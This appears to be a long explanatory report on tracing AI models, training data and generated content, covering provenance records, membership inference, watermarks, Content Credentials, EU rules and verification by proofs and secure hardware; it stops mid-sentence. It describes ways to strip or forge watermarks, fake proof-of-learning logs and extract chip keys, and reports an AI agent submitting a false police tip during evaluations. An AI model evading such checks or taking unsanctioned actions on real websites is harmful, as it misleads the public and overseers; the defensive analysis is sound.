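Nierbeck and Goodyear work on Apache Sourcelume, an open-source project that aims to give datasets a common, machine-readable record. The Apache Software Foundation's *The Apache® Software Foundation Announces New Top-Level Projects* (2026) announced Sourcelume as a top-level project on 27 August. It builds on existing formats for describing datasets and adds signatures and a registry where others can look up the records.

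By November 2026, Sourcelume had two types of record. The first covers a dataset's origin, licence and chain of custody. Sourcelume's developers tried it on a public corpus called DFM Mímir, working through the tables in the corpus's own report. The second covers a model's training data. It links to each dataset's record and gives the number of tokens used from each, and the model's developer must label the list "complete", "partial" or "undisclosed". The label is useful because in most other formats an empty field could mean that the developer had no data to report, forgot to report it or refused to.

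Nierbeck and Goodyear say that Sourcelume doesn't judge whether a licensing claim is true. A developer could sign a list as "complete" and leave out a pirated book collection. The signature would at least tie the false statement to the developer, which could matter in a later dispute. Adoption is probably a bigger problem, since developers who face copyright lawsuits have good reason to choose "undisclosed".

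### What is lost in synthetic data

Developers also train models on text that other models generate, as NVIDIA does with Qwen's output. Suppose the medical firm uses F to write 50,000 artificial clinic letters and another company trains a model, S, on them. F's training shaped every artificial letter, so nobody can trace a particular one to specific real letters. The best available record links the whole artificial set to F, and F to the whole set of real letters.

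Without that link, S appears to have no connection to any patient. If a patient later withdraws consent, the firm can identify F as affected, but the developers of S will never hear about the withdrawal. A search of S's training data would not find the patient's letter or a known poisoned document, even though F could have passed on what it learned from either. The licence terms on the real letters are also lost, and if an artificial letter gives the wrong dose of a drug, there is no original to check it against.

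To prevent this, the record of a synthetic dataset needs the hash of the exact model that generated it and a link to that model's own lineage. It should also include the prompts, any documents supplied to the model, the settings that control randomness, the date, the terms on which the developer obtained the outputs, and any later filtering or human editing. One way to make the link, described in C2PA's guidance, is to list the model as an "ingredient" of its output so that a reader can look up the model's provenance. But the dataset's developer has to keep that information when collecting the text, and a developer who bought transcripts from a reseller may not know which model generated them.

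### What California and the EU require

Two laws now require developers to disclose some information about their training data. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, explains that California's Training Data Transparency Act (AB 2013), in effect since 1 January 2026, requires a "high-level summary" in twelve categories. These include the types of data, how the developer acquired and cleaned it, and whether it contains copyrighted, private or synthetic material. The EU's AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content.

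Early disclosures under these laws have been vague. OpenAI's, for example, lists publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. Orr points out that copyright holders can't tell from this list whether OpenAI used their work. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that California doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works, so an artist might learn only the name of a dataset and the period when the developer collected it.

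xAI is challenging even those summaries in court, arguing that the Californian law forces it to reveal trade secrets and violates its freedom of speech. In March a federal judge refused to block enforcement against the company, and on 18 November xAI asked an appeals court to reverse that decision. The appeals court had not published a ruling by 28 November.

Orr's main objection is that a list of contents doesn't explain why a developer chose them. A security team that learns a website hosted poisoned pages in April has a more practical problem. It needs to know whether the developer downloaded the pages that month, whether they passed the filters, and which versions of the model were trained on them. The team couldn't answer these questions from a summary without dates, hashes and version numbers, even if the summary named every website.

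Publishing everything would create a different risk, because an attacker can use a list of addresses to choose which expired domains to buy. Neither summary duty requires this, but a reasonable compromise might be for the developer to keep the full record private, publish a hash of it to prevent undetected changes, and answer specific questions from auditors and security teams.

### Testing whether a model saw one text

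If a developer won't disclose its training data, the owner of a text can try membership inference, which tests the null hypothesis that the text was not in that data. Some tests for distillation also use membership inference. Most methods take the probability that the model assigns to the text and correct for how predictable the text is. For example, one method uses only the least likely words, and another compares the probability with how much an ordinary compression program shrinks the text.

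This often fails on large language models because they are trained on most texts only once, among trillions of tokens. Each text therefore leaves very little trace in the model, as the coin-flip experiment with OLMo 2 also showed.

Some early results looked much better because the benchmark was flawed. WikiMIA, a common test set, used older Wikipedia articles as the training examples and articles from after the models' training as the unseen ones. In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) replaced the older articles with others that the Pythia models had never trained on. A leading method still labelled these as training data, with an AUC of 0.7, because it was detecting the age of the articles. In *CheckMIABench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite a simpler demonstration, in which a program that only counted words, without querying a language model, identified 94.7%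 of the older articles at a false positive rate of 5%.

Wang and colleagues built a fairer test by taking Pythia models partway through training and comparing text already used in training with text that came later in the same shuffled order. For models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the AUCs of six published methods ranged from 0.487 to 0.513, and none was significantly better than guessing. With thresholds that wrongly flagged 1% of the texts not yet used, the methods identified between 0.6% and 2.5% of the texts the models had trained on. The results may not hold for every kind of data, and earlier research had more success with computer code.

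Stronger methods exist, but they take a lot of compute. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained many reference models for comparison. They could detect some training examples in models with up to 1 billion parameters, but the AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings, which is far too low to support an accusation about one text.

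Fine-tuning data should be easier to detect, because developers often train on a small dataset several times. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) tests this situation with 10,000 texts, each used three times to train each model. For each text, its method needs only one pass through the suspect model and one through a reference model. The medical firm's clinic letters are therefore probably easier to detect than the web pages used to train B.

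### Testing a whole collection

An author has usually written many texts, and weak evidence that a model was trained on each one can add up. Dataset inference, as Maini and colleagues apply it to language models, compares the author's published texts with unpublished ones of the same kind, such as unused drafts. The null hypothesis is that the model responds to both groups in the same way.

The tester first divides each group in half. The tester then calculates several membership scores for every text in the first halves and trains a simple model to find the combination of scores that best separates published from unpublished texts. Finally, the tester applies that combination to the second halves and uses a t-test to check whether the two groups' average scores differ. The test needs separate halves because, with enough scores to choose from, some combination will always appear to separate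 the texts used to find it.

Suppose the average scores of two groups of texts differ by a tenth of a standard deviation. The score is almost useless for classifying a single text, with an AUC of about 0.53. The p-value would typically be about 0.31 with 50 texts in each group, 0.06 with 500 and 0.0000003 with 5,000.

Maini and colleagues tested Pythia on text from the Pile, where they knew which parts the models had trained on. With 1,000 passages, the p-value was below 0.1 for every part of the dataset. When they compared two groups of unseen text, every p-value was above 0.5, so a threshold of 0.1 produced no false accusations, although it would normally allow them in one comparison in ten. In a perfectly calibrated test, about half of these p-values would have been below 0.5, so the test seems conservative, and its p-values aren't exact error rates.

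Suitable unpublished texts are hard to find. Drafts may be rougher than published work, and a model could assign higher probability to the published versions for that reason alone, which would give the test the same flaw as WikiMIA. The comparison isn't valid if a program that only counts words can tell the two groups apart, so the author should check this before testing the suspect model.

Like the order test, dataset inference needs the model's token probabilities, which Maini and colleagues expect a court or another trusted third party to obtain. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a method that needs only the model's written answers. The tester briefly fine-tunes the suspect model on some of the disputed texts, then checks whether its outputs differ from those for texts it can't have seen. This works only if the provider lets customers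 fine-tune the model.

### Planting trap sentences

An owner who plans ahead can avoid having to find comparable texts. Suppose a publisher writes 1,000 pairs of invented sentences and flips a coin for each pair to decide which sentence to put on its website and which to keep secret. When a new model comes out, the publisher checks which sentence in each pair the model assigns the higher probability.

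The null hypothesis is that the model's training data didn't depend on the coin flips. If that is true, the published sentence should win about 500 times, with a standard deviation of about 16. If it wins 550 times, the p-value is about 0.0009. This calculation is valid for any model and any style of writing, because the publisher made the random choice. As with planted marks, the publisher should commit to the pairs and coin flips with a dated hash before the model's release.

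The false positive rate is therefore easy to control, but detection is less certain. If seeing a sentence once makes it win only 52% of the time, 1,000 pairs would typically give a p-value of about 0.10. The publisher would need around 10,000 pairs to reach a p-value of about 0.00003. Repeating each trap on many pages should strengthen the effect, but developers routinely remove duplicates, and their quality filters may reject sentences that look like nonsense. Traps that sound natural could mislead human readers, and software that extracts text from web pages may skip any that the publisher hides.

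A successful test also doesn't prove that the developer visited the publisher's website, because the developer could have downloaded a copy elsewhere. A publisher that licenses its archive to several companies can reduce this uncertainty by putting different traps in each company's copy. A match would then show which company's copy was used but, as with a marked model, not who passed it on.

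## Tracing generated text and images to the system that made them

The reader of T, the paragraph in the earlier example, has neither the model that wrote it nor that model's training data. The memorisation-order test needs far more text than one paragraph, so this reader can probably trace T only if the provider marked it. Providers use two kinds of mark: Content Credentials, which are signed records attached to a file, and output watermarks, which are signals hidden in the words or pixels.

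### Signed records attached to files

Content Credentials follow the C2PA standard. When an image generator makes a picture, its software writes a list of statements about it, such as which tool made it, when, and that it came from an AI model. The software hashes the statements and the picture, puts the hashes into a short document, and signs that document with the company's certificate. The statements, hashes and signature form a manifest, which the software stores in a part of the image file excluded from the picture's hash.

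A viewer's software recomputes the hashes, checks the signature and confirms that a trusted authority issued the certificate. As with a signed model, the statements can pass these checks and still be false.

Now suppose a designer crops the picture in a program that supports the standard. The program keeps the first manifest and adds a second, with a hash of the cropped picture, a record of the crop, and a link to the original as an "ingredient". If a newspaper then brightens the picture, its software adds a third manifest. A reader can follow the links back to the image generator, but can't recompute the first hash without the original picture, so the reader has to trust that the designer's program checked the original when opening it.

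The chain survives only if every tool along the way cooperates.

| What happens to the picture | What a later viewer finds |
|---|---|
| A supporting program edits it | A new manifest linked to the old one |
| Another program changes the pixels and leaves the old manifest in place | A hash that doesn't match |
| A platform re-encodes it and drops the metadata | No credentials |
| A supporting program then edits the stripped copy | A valid manifest that starts with that edit and omits the AI origin |

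A mismatch warns the viewer that something changed, but a file stripped of its credentials looks the same as one that never had any. Taking a screenshot has the same effect as stripping them. As a partial remedy, C2PA allows the generator to also hide an identifier in the pixels and keep a copy of the manifest online. Software can then look up the manifest if the identifier survives and somebody maintains the online store.

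Plain text has no place to store a manifest. A draft of the EU's code of practice on marking, quoted in comments by the human rights organisation WITNESS (2026), encouraged providers to offer a signed certificate for text as a separate download. This would let writers disclose their use of AI, but anyone who wanted to hide it could withhold the certificate.

### Counting green words

A watermark in the text itself needs no separate file. The best-known design is the green-list method, whose traces another model can pick up by training on the text. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. At each step, the key and the preceding token make a fraction γ of the vocabulary green, and the software slightly favours those tokens. A tester, who needs the key but not the model, counts the green tokens, g, among the T tokens of the text and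 calculates:

z = (g − γT) ÷ √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator of z is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would produce, and the denominator is the standard deviation. With 200 tokens and γ = 0.25, unmarked text should have about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 6.1. If the tester counts 90, z is 40 ÷ 6.1, or about 6.5. Unmarked text would score that high less than once in a billion times.

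Rewriting the text lowers z, by an amount that depends on which words change.

| Change to the 200 tokens | Expected green tokens | z |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 6.5 |
| Someone rewrites the second half | 70 | 3.3 |
| Someone rewrites the last three quarters | 60 | 1.6 |
| Someone replaces every second token | 50 | 0 |

In the second row, the untouched half still has about 45 green tokens, while the new half has the 25 expected by chance. The last row involves no more rewriting than the second, but the rewriting removes the whole signal because the green list depends on the preceding token, and every surviving token now follows a different one.

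A score of 3.3 is still fairly good evidence about one suspicious text, since the chance of 70 or more green tokens is about 1 in 1,000 by exact calculation. As with planted marks, it is much weaker evidence in bulk screening, where a university checking 50,000 essays written without AI would wrongly flag about 50.

Longer texts make the watermark easier to detect, because the excess of green tokens grows faster than the standard deviation. If someone rewrites half of an 800-token text, z is back to 6.5.

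### SynthID and Claude's watermark

The green-list method makes some words more likely than the model would have, which can affect quality. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text changes only how the software makes its random choices (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024, *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*).

At each step, the software draws several candidate tokens from the model's usual probabilities, so a likely token may appear more than once. The candidates then compete in a knockout tournament. In each round, the key and the preceding tokens give every candidate a score of 0 or 1 that behaves like a coin flip. The higher score wins, ties are broken at random, and the final winner becomes the next token. Because the scores are effectively random, no token is more likely overall than before. A tester with the key can recalculate the scores, which should average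 about 0.5 in ordinary text and more in watermarked text.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (14 August 2026) announced that future Claude models would use a version of this method. For example, after "The weather today was cold and…", Claude might write "overcast" or "grey", and the key determines which. Anthropic found no effect on quality in its internal tests. It also cites Google's trial on live Gemini traffic, in which users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not differ statistically significantly between watermarked and unwatermarked responses.

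The watermark can carry a signal only where the model has a real choice of words. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia…", only "Mathematica" is right, so that word can't carry a signal. Factual passages, computer code and short texts therefore carry weaker marks. If Claude corrects only the grammar in someone's essay, there may be too few corrections for the watermark to be detected.

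Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models that now support the text watermark, including several released before August. For six of them, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control randomness. The watermark also applies when customers use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services.

Most people can't check for it, though. Anthropic has limited its text detector to a private preview for groups such as regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, along with some companies that have to check their own output. Someone who receives a paragraph by email is not much better off than the reader of T. Limiting access is reasonable, because someone who can query a detector freely can keep editing a text until it passes.

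Files are easier to check because Claude attaches Content Credentials to supported formats such as PNG and JPEG, and anyone can read the credentials with Anthropic's free checker. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* points out that the announcement didn't cover audio or video, since Claude doesn't natively generate either.

Google uses a different SynthID watermark for images. One neural network makes tiny changes across the pixels, and another is trained to detect them even after ordinary edits. Because the watermark is in the pixels rather than the metadata, it can survive a screenshot.

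### How marks get lost

Credentials probably disappear most often on social media platforms. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded a fake video made with OpenAI's Sora, which attaches Content Credentials, to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description. The test used one video, so it doesn't give a failure rate for each platform.

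Text watermarks can survive paraphrasing if the text is long enough. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) found that after people thoroughly paraphrased watermarked text, detecting the watermark took about 800 tokens on average, at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. A long article has that many tokens, but most emails and social media posts do not.

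Translation does more damage to a watermark because it replaces every word. In *Can Watermarks Survive Translation?*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had a model answer in one language and then translated the answer into another. Detection fell to roughly chance, and the text lost no quality.

Image watermarks that survive cropping and compression can still fail against deliberate removal. Kassis and Hengartner's *UnMarker* (2025) describes an attack that needs neither the watermark's key nor access to its detector. After the attack, even the most resistant scheme tested had a detection rate of only 43%.

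Anthropic accepts that a complete rewrite will remove Claude's text watermark, but says it is then arguable whether the text is still AI-generated. That is a fair point if a person did the rewriting, but not if an unmarked model paraphrased Claude's answer, because the result is still entirely machine-written and no longer has Claude's mark.

### Forged and misleading marks

Even when the cryptography works as designed, a signature is only as trustworthy as the device that makes it. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its image authentication service and revoked the certificates it had issued for its Z6III camera. A photographer had found that the camera's multiple-exposure mode would accept a picture from the memory card that the camera had not taken, combine it with a new, black exposure, and sign the result as the camera's own.

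Revoking the certificates stopped further forgeries, but it cast doubt on honest users' genuine pictures as well as the forged ones, because the signatures on genuine and forged pictures from the same camera look the same.

People can also forge text watermarks. An attacker can send many queries to a watermarked model, learn which words the watermark makes more likely in which contexts, then write text that uses those words more often. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev did this to several green-list schemes in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024), for under $50 and with an average success rate above 80%. A forger could use the method to make a defamatory text look like the output of a particular company's model.

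Discrediting a genuine file often requires no forgery. Anthropic warns that a file or text can carry Claude's mark because somebody used Claude to convert, translate or proofread it. Someone who wanted to discredit a genuine photograph could therefore run it through an AI tool and point to the credential the tool adds. The credential would accurately record that the tool processed the file, but many viewers would take it to mean that the photograph is fake.

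### Text that people and models write together

Mixed human and AI authorship is now normal. Uko (2026), in *Claude will now watermark all content generated using its tools*, cites an analysis by the marketing software company Ahrefs of about 900,000 new web pages from 2025. Roughly three quarters of the pages contained some machine-written text. Most of these pages probably can't be classified simply as AI-generated or not.

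A watermark score can't show whether a model wrote all of a text or only part of it. In the green-list example, 200 tokens written entirely by the model give a z-score of 6.5, and so does an 800-token text in which a person wrote half. The share of green tokens is 45% in the first text and 35% in the second, but a purely machine-written text on a factual subject could also come out at 35%, because the model had fewer words to choose from. Anthropic states that detection of Claude's watermark can't distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this".

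Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), text that mixes human and AI writing counts as synthetic content, which providers must mark. Summaries and substantial paraphrases need a mark, but spelling and grammar corrections, minor stylistic polishing and AI translations are exempt.

If a journalist writes an article in Polish and Claude translates it into English, the translation carries a strong watermark because Claude chose every English word. Yet under the guidelines the translation needs no mark, and most readers would call the journalist the author. If the journalist instead writes in English and Claude tightens a few sentences, the watermark may be too weak to detect, even if one of those sentences now makes a different claim.

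A record of how a file was made and edited would be more useful than a verdict on its origin. Content Credentials can list which tools generated, translated or cropped a file, and in what order, but they are seldom still attached when the file reaches a reader.

### What the EU requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI systems to put machine-readable marks on the text, images, audio and video their systems generate, and to supply a means of detecting those marks. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), systems already on the market before that date had until 2 December to comply. Content generated before August needs no mark.

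Businesses that use these systems have a separate duty to label deepfakes, and AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper could therefore lawfully publish an article drafted by Claude with a hidden watermark but no notice to readers. Breaching either duty can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

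The Act requires marking to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable. Garina (2026) notes in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that no single technique currently meets all four requirements, which is why the voluntary code of practice combines several. Garina adds that no common benchmarks exist, so providers will at first test their own marks. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, summarises providers' commitments under the code as signed metadata, an imperceptible watermark and free detection. Providers who sign also agree not to strip existing metadata intentionally when their systems transform a file, as far as is technically feasible.

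Someone with an image of unknown origin may currently have to try each provider's detector. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to fix this, either with a shared standard that sends a query to the right detector or with a public signpost in the content that names the detector. A signpost would be simple, but it would also show anyone trying to forge or remove a mark where to look.

By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed the code, including 103 that signed the section for providers, according to the European Commission (2026). The signatories included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not xAI, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Companies that offer their systems in the EU without signing still have to comply and show regulators how they are complying.

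The biggest omission is probably that Article 50 doesn't require social networks that merely spread other people's content to preserve marks, although the Commission "strongly" encourages them to. A provider could therefore comply in full, and its users' followers might still never see a credential. The guidelines also don't require a full record of where content came from and how it changed.

### The risk to people behind the content

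A detailed record can expose the people who made or appear in the content. WITNESS warned in April that the draft code protected privacy in its provisions on watermarks and logging but not in its provision on signed metadata, which was the most widely applicable. It expected providers to disagree over what counts as personal data in such a record. It was also concerned that people could be harmed if others saw details that had been included without their consent.

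A video of police violence may be more credible if its provenance record gives the camera, time and place. The same information could lead the police to the person who filmed it, or to the source who passed it to a reporter. Deleting the whole record would protect them but make the video easier to dismiss as fake.

WITNESS proposed making data about tools, models and the order of operations mandatory, and leaving out data about people and circumstances by default. The final code tells providers to leave privacy-sensitive details out of the richer metadata unless they are strictly necessary or the user asks for them, but that metadata remains optional, including the history of tools that WITNESS wanted to make mandatory.

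Claude's watermark avoids the problem by carrying no information about the user, organisation or conversation. As a result, it can connect a text to Claude but can't help Anthropic identify the account that requested a fraudulent letter or collected answers for distillation. A separate key for each account could do that, but would be hard to reconcile with the Commission's guidance that marking should not process information about the content's creator. A provider that wanted such keys for security would need a separate legal basis and would have to protect the list linking keys to customers.

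### Models that add no mark

All of these methods depend on the provider. SynthID-Text and the green-list method work in the software that chooses each token, not in the model's weights, so someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it with different software and get unmarked text. Image generators often add their watermark in a separate final step, which a user can delete from the code.

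Developers can instead train a model so that its weights produce the watermark, but later fine-tuning may weaken it. In the running example, the laboratory could train B to favour certain words. The medical firm, the hobbyist and the hosting company then each change the weights before Q writes T, and these changes could weaken the watermark even if none of them intends any harm.

EU rules require a company that offers an open-source AI system in the EU to mark the system's output. A company that modifies a system and releases it under its own name has the same duty. A developer who publishes only a model's weights does not, though the Commission encourages marking at that stage. WITNESS argued that later duties cannot close this gap, because private individuals who run the weights at home have no obligation either, and some of them produce disinformation. It wanted base-model developers to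 build marking into their models, fine-tuners to preserve it where feasible, and hosting sites to check for it.

That would reduce the amount of unmarked text people produce by accident. It wouldn't stop a determined propagandist, who could use an older model or remove the mark. Software that recognises AI writing by its style doesn't need a mark, but it can at best flag a text as looking machine-written. Garina reports that the code's drafters don't yet consider forensic detection reliable enough.

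A missing mark is very weak evidence of where a text came from. The text may come from a person, a model that doesn't mark its output, or a model whose marked output someone has since paraphrased.

### Agents that act on other people's websites

Agents create a further problem because they take actions as well as produce text. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. According to *Fortune*, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

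The tip was marked as spam, so it may have done little harm, but nothing suggests it was labelled as AI-generated. Anthropic hadn't yet announced its text watermark, and a tip of a few sentences would probably be too short for one anyway. Anthropic could search its own logs, but the police had only a web form message that anyone could have sent.

The EU's marking duty would not have solved this. Under the Commission's guidelines, text that an agent writes for a human reader needs a mark, but its web requests and browser actions don't, because they don't count as synthetic content. A separate rule requires agents that interact directly with people to disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they act. Developers who can't predict whether an agent will deal with people should design it to make these disclosures whenever such contact is reasonably likely. A tip form is a borderline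 case, because a detective may read the message but the agent may never get a reply.

A signature on the request would be more useful to the website than a watermark in the message. The agent's operator signs each request, and the site checks the signature. A police site could then label the tip, refuse it or contact the operator the same day. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already identifies itself this way. As with other marks, a missing signature doesn't show whether a person or an agent sent the request, because people's browsers don't sign requests either and an agent that controls an ordinary browser can look just like its user.

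## Verifying training, storage and serving with proofs and secure hardware

A developer can sign a false record, and forensic tests can find a copy only after somebody has made it. Three kinds of mechanism are meant to narrow these gaps. Proofs of training let an outsider check how a developer produced a model's weights. Encrypted storage limits which machines can read the weights. Checks on serving test whether an API runs the advertised model.

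### Repeating parts of a training run

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed that developers log enough of a training run for someone else to repeat parts of it. The developer saves a checkpoint (a copy of the weights) at regular intervals and records the settings, which examples went into each step, and hashes of those examples. The developer then encrypts the log for the verifier, signs it and can add a timestamp, which stops a thief from submitting the same log as their own.

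The verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the training steps that follow it and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The two rarely match exactly, because hardware and software introduce small numerical differences, so the verifier accepts any distance below a set tolerance. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as training, so the verifier repeats only the steps behind the few largest changes in each pass through the data. Jia and colleagues expected a forger's shortcuts to appear as unusually large jumps.

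The verifier also checks where the run began. If the developer claims to have trained from scratch, the verifier runs a statistical test to check that the starting weights look random. A fine-tuned model also needs a proof for its parent, so the logs form a lineage chain. Without these checks, someone who stole a model could train it for a few more steps and claim that the stolen weights were a random starting point.

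Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) showed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that forging such a log takes almost no computation. Suppose genuine training moves the weights 5 units between checkpoints and the tolerance is 0.2. A forger holds stolen weights that lie 50 units from a random starting point. The forger draws a straight line between the two, places false checkpoints every 0.05 units along it, and claims to have used a learning rate close to zero. When the verifier repeats a segment, the weights hardly move, so they end up about 0.05 units from the next false checkpoint, well within the tolerance.

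This attack worked on two image classifiers even when the verifier checked every segment. Tightening the tolerance doesn't help much, because the forger can add more checkpoints while honest logs begin to fail verification. Fang and colleagues also defeated the rule of checking the largest updates. They made five large, genuine updates in each pass through the data and invented the rest, so a verifier who checked the five largest found nothing wrong. They concluded that nobody can prove a scheme of this kind secure without a better theory of how training behaves.

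*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) aims only to make cheating unprofitable. In its experiments, checking 50 of 1,000 passes through the data took 6.1% of the training time. The approach seems suitable for a company that pays others to train its models. It is less reassuring in an ownership dispute, where a stolen model could be worth far more than it cost to train.

### Checking which data a developer used

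In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) added two defences. The first makes the data determine the random choices in training. The developer hashes every example, combines the hashes with a short random number and hashes the result to get a seed. That seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one bit of one example produces an unrelated order, so a forger can't easily design a dataset to fit weights that already exist.

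The other defence, like the order test for hosted models, relies on recent examples leaving the strongest trace. Each checkpoint should therefore show a jump in performance on the examples the developer claims to have just used. Checkpoints faked by interpolating along a straight line show no such jump. Testing 1% of the examples takes about 1.3% as much computation as the original run, plus the computation needed to repeat any suspicious segments. The experiments used GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and Pythia models with up to 1 billion.

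Undisclosed data is the main weakness, since a verifier can't test for examples it doesn't know about. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% computer code to the data for one training segment, the weights changed by a suspicious amount, and repeating the segment exposed the difference. A much smaller addition could go undetected. Choi and colleagues say the method can't yet detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors, and Souly and colleagues later planted a backdoor with only 250 documents.

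The method also excludes reinforcement learning, in which the data isn't known in advance. Reinforcement learning is now a large part of how developers train reasoning models. Finally, the verifier has to see the data, code and weights, and needs hardware that can repeat segments of the run. A leading laboratory seems very unlikely to give an outsider all that, though a secure facility that both sides trust might make it possible.

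### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the weights. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without disclosing them. Software then rewrites the model's calculations as equations in whole numbers modulo a prime. Most of these equations involve long sums, because every entry in a matrix product is a sum. The sumcheck procedure reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n rounds of random questions, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. A developer who lies about the total will almost certainly give an inconsistent answer. For functions that are awkward to write as equations, the proof shows that each input-output pair appears in an agreed table.

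Checking a proof typically takes a few seconds or less. Producing one takes much longer, as these figures collected in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) show. They come from different hardware and security settings, so they are only roughly comparable.

| What the proof covers | Parameters | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|
| One pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 803 seconds |
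| One step of training an adapter | 3–13 billion | 122–249 seconds |
| A finished model's score on 512 tokens | 13 billion | 131 seconds |

The adapter proof takes about 1,000 times as long as the training step. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), which ties such proofs to a record of the training data, reports proving times of 17 to 31 seconds per step. At 17 seconds, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take about two days. That delay might be acceptable for a medical model that a regulator has to approve, but probably not for routine fine-tuning.

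Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) say in *zkLLMPoT* that proving a complete training run is still impractical for large models, so they prove the result of training instead. The developer commits to the finished weights, an auditor then chooses test passages, and the developer proves the model's score on them. Because the commitment comes first, the developer can't adjust the model to suit the test. The 131 seconds in the table covers the main operations that their prototype measures. But the proof doesn't show which data the developer used, or even that the developer trained the model, so someone who had stolen B could pass the same audit.

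Proofs of single answers are improving faster. *Sable* (2026) reports cutting proving time per parameter and token by a factor of 40 to 64, compared with the older system behind the 803-second figure. Part of the gain comes from a faster graphics processor. Sable doesn't yet hide the model's weights. Anthropic's FlashProve hides them and achieves a similar rate on a much larger mixture-of-experts model.

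Proofs with weaker guarantees take much less computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to every intermediate value in a calculation, then reveals a few that the verifier selects. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof with Llama-2-7B. The lightweight proof is much larger than a full one, reveals some of the weights, and relies partly on an assumption that different models produce clearly different internal values.

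### Releasing a key only to approved machines

None of these proofs prevents copying. Suppose the laboratory lets a hospital run B in the hospital's own data centre. Once the hospital can read B's weights, only a contract protects the laboratory. Under the Weight Custody Manifest, a draft standard that the security company OPAQUE released in September 2026, the weights stay encrypted until the hospital's machine shows that it meets agreed conditions. The standard relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that can prove to outsiders which software it is running.

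The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, written by OPAQUE's chief platform officer, explains the process, which begins with a policy. The laboratory and a custodian, who runs the service that holds the decryption key, both sign a manifest that identifies the weights and lists measurements of the approved serving software. These measurements identify software much as hashes identify files.

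When the hospital starts the software, the processor measures it. The key service sends a single-use challenge, and the processor signs a statement containing the challenge, the measurement and a temporary public key created for that launch. The policy can require similar evidence from the graphics processor.

The key service checks the signatures, confirms that nobody has revoked the certificates, and checks that the measurement is on the approved list. If all three checks pass, it encrypts the model's key so that only the software that supplied the evidence can read it. An attacker who forwards valid evidence from another machine would therefore receive a key they can't decrypt.

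The permission also expires. The software must renew it at set intervals or stop serving the model and erase the key. This lets the laboratory withdraw access later, provided the software erases the key and the hospital can't interfere with the clock.

The public demonstration covers only the decision to release the key. It releases a placeholder key for an approved measurement and withholds it if the measurement changes. Pogorelec (2026) notes in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the demonstration runs as an ordinary Python program on synthetic evidence, without a real chip. The 91 published tests also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of graphics processors. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers, but the public demonstration doesn't reproduce that trial.

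### Weaknesses of secure hardware

An approved measurement shows which software is running, but not whether that software is safe. If the approved program has a function that exports the weights, the hardware will protect the program while it exports them. Somebody has to review the code before adding it to the list, and again after every update.

The arrangement also depends on the chip maker's keys and firmware, and on the chip not leaking secrets through side channels such as timing. An attacker who extracts a chip's signing key can forge evidence for any software.

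The TEE.fail attack, published in October 2025, recovered such keys from fully updated Intel servers by tapping the memory bus with equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, which is hard to get in a well-guarded cloud data centre. But the Weight Custody Manifest is meant to protect a model from customers who run it on their own premises and therefore have that access. For a very valuable model, having an independent data centre operate the hardware would probably be safer.

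### Comparing an API's answers with the published model

A company that hosts a model behind an API can save money by substituting a smaller model, storing the weights with fewer bits, shortening the context or reusing an old answer. Customers see only the text it returns, so they may not notice. Lineage tests could show that the hosted model descends from B, but a quantised copy of B would also pass them.

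Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated this as a comparison between two groups of answers. The customer sends the same prompts many times to the API and to a trusted copy of the published model, then measures how similar the answers are within each group and between the groups:

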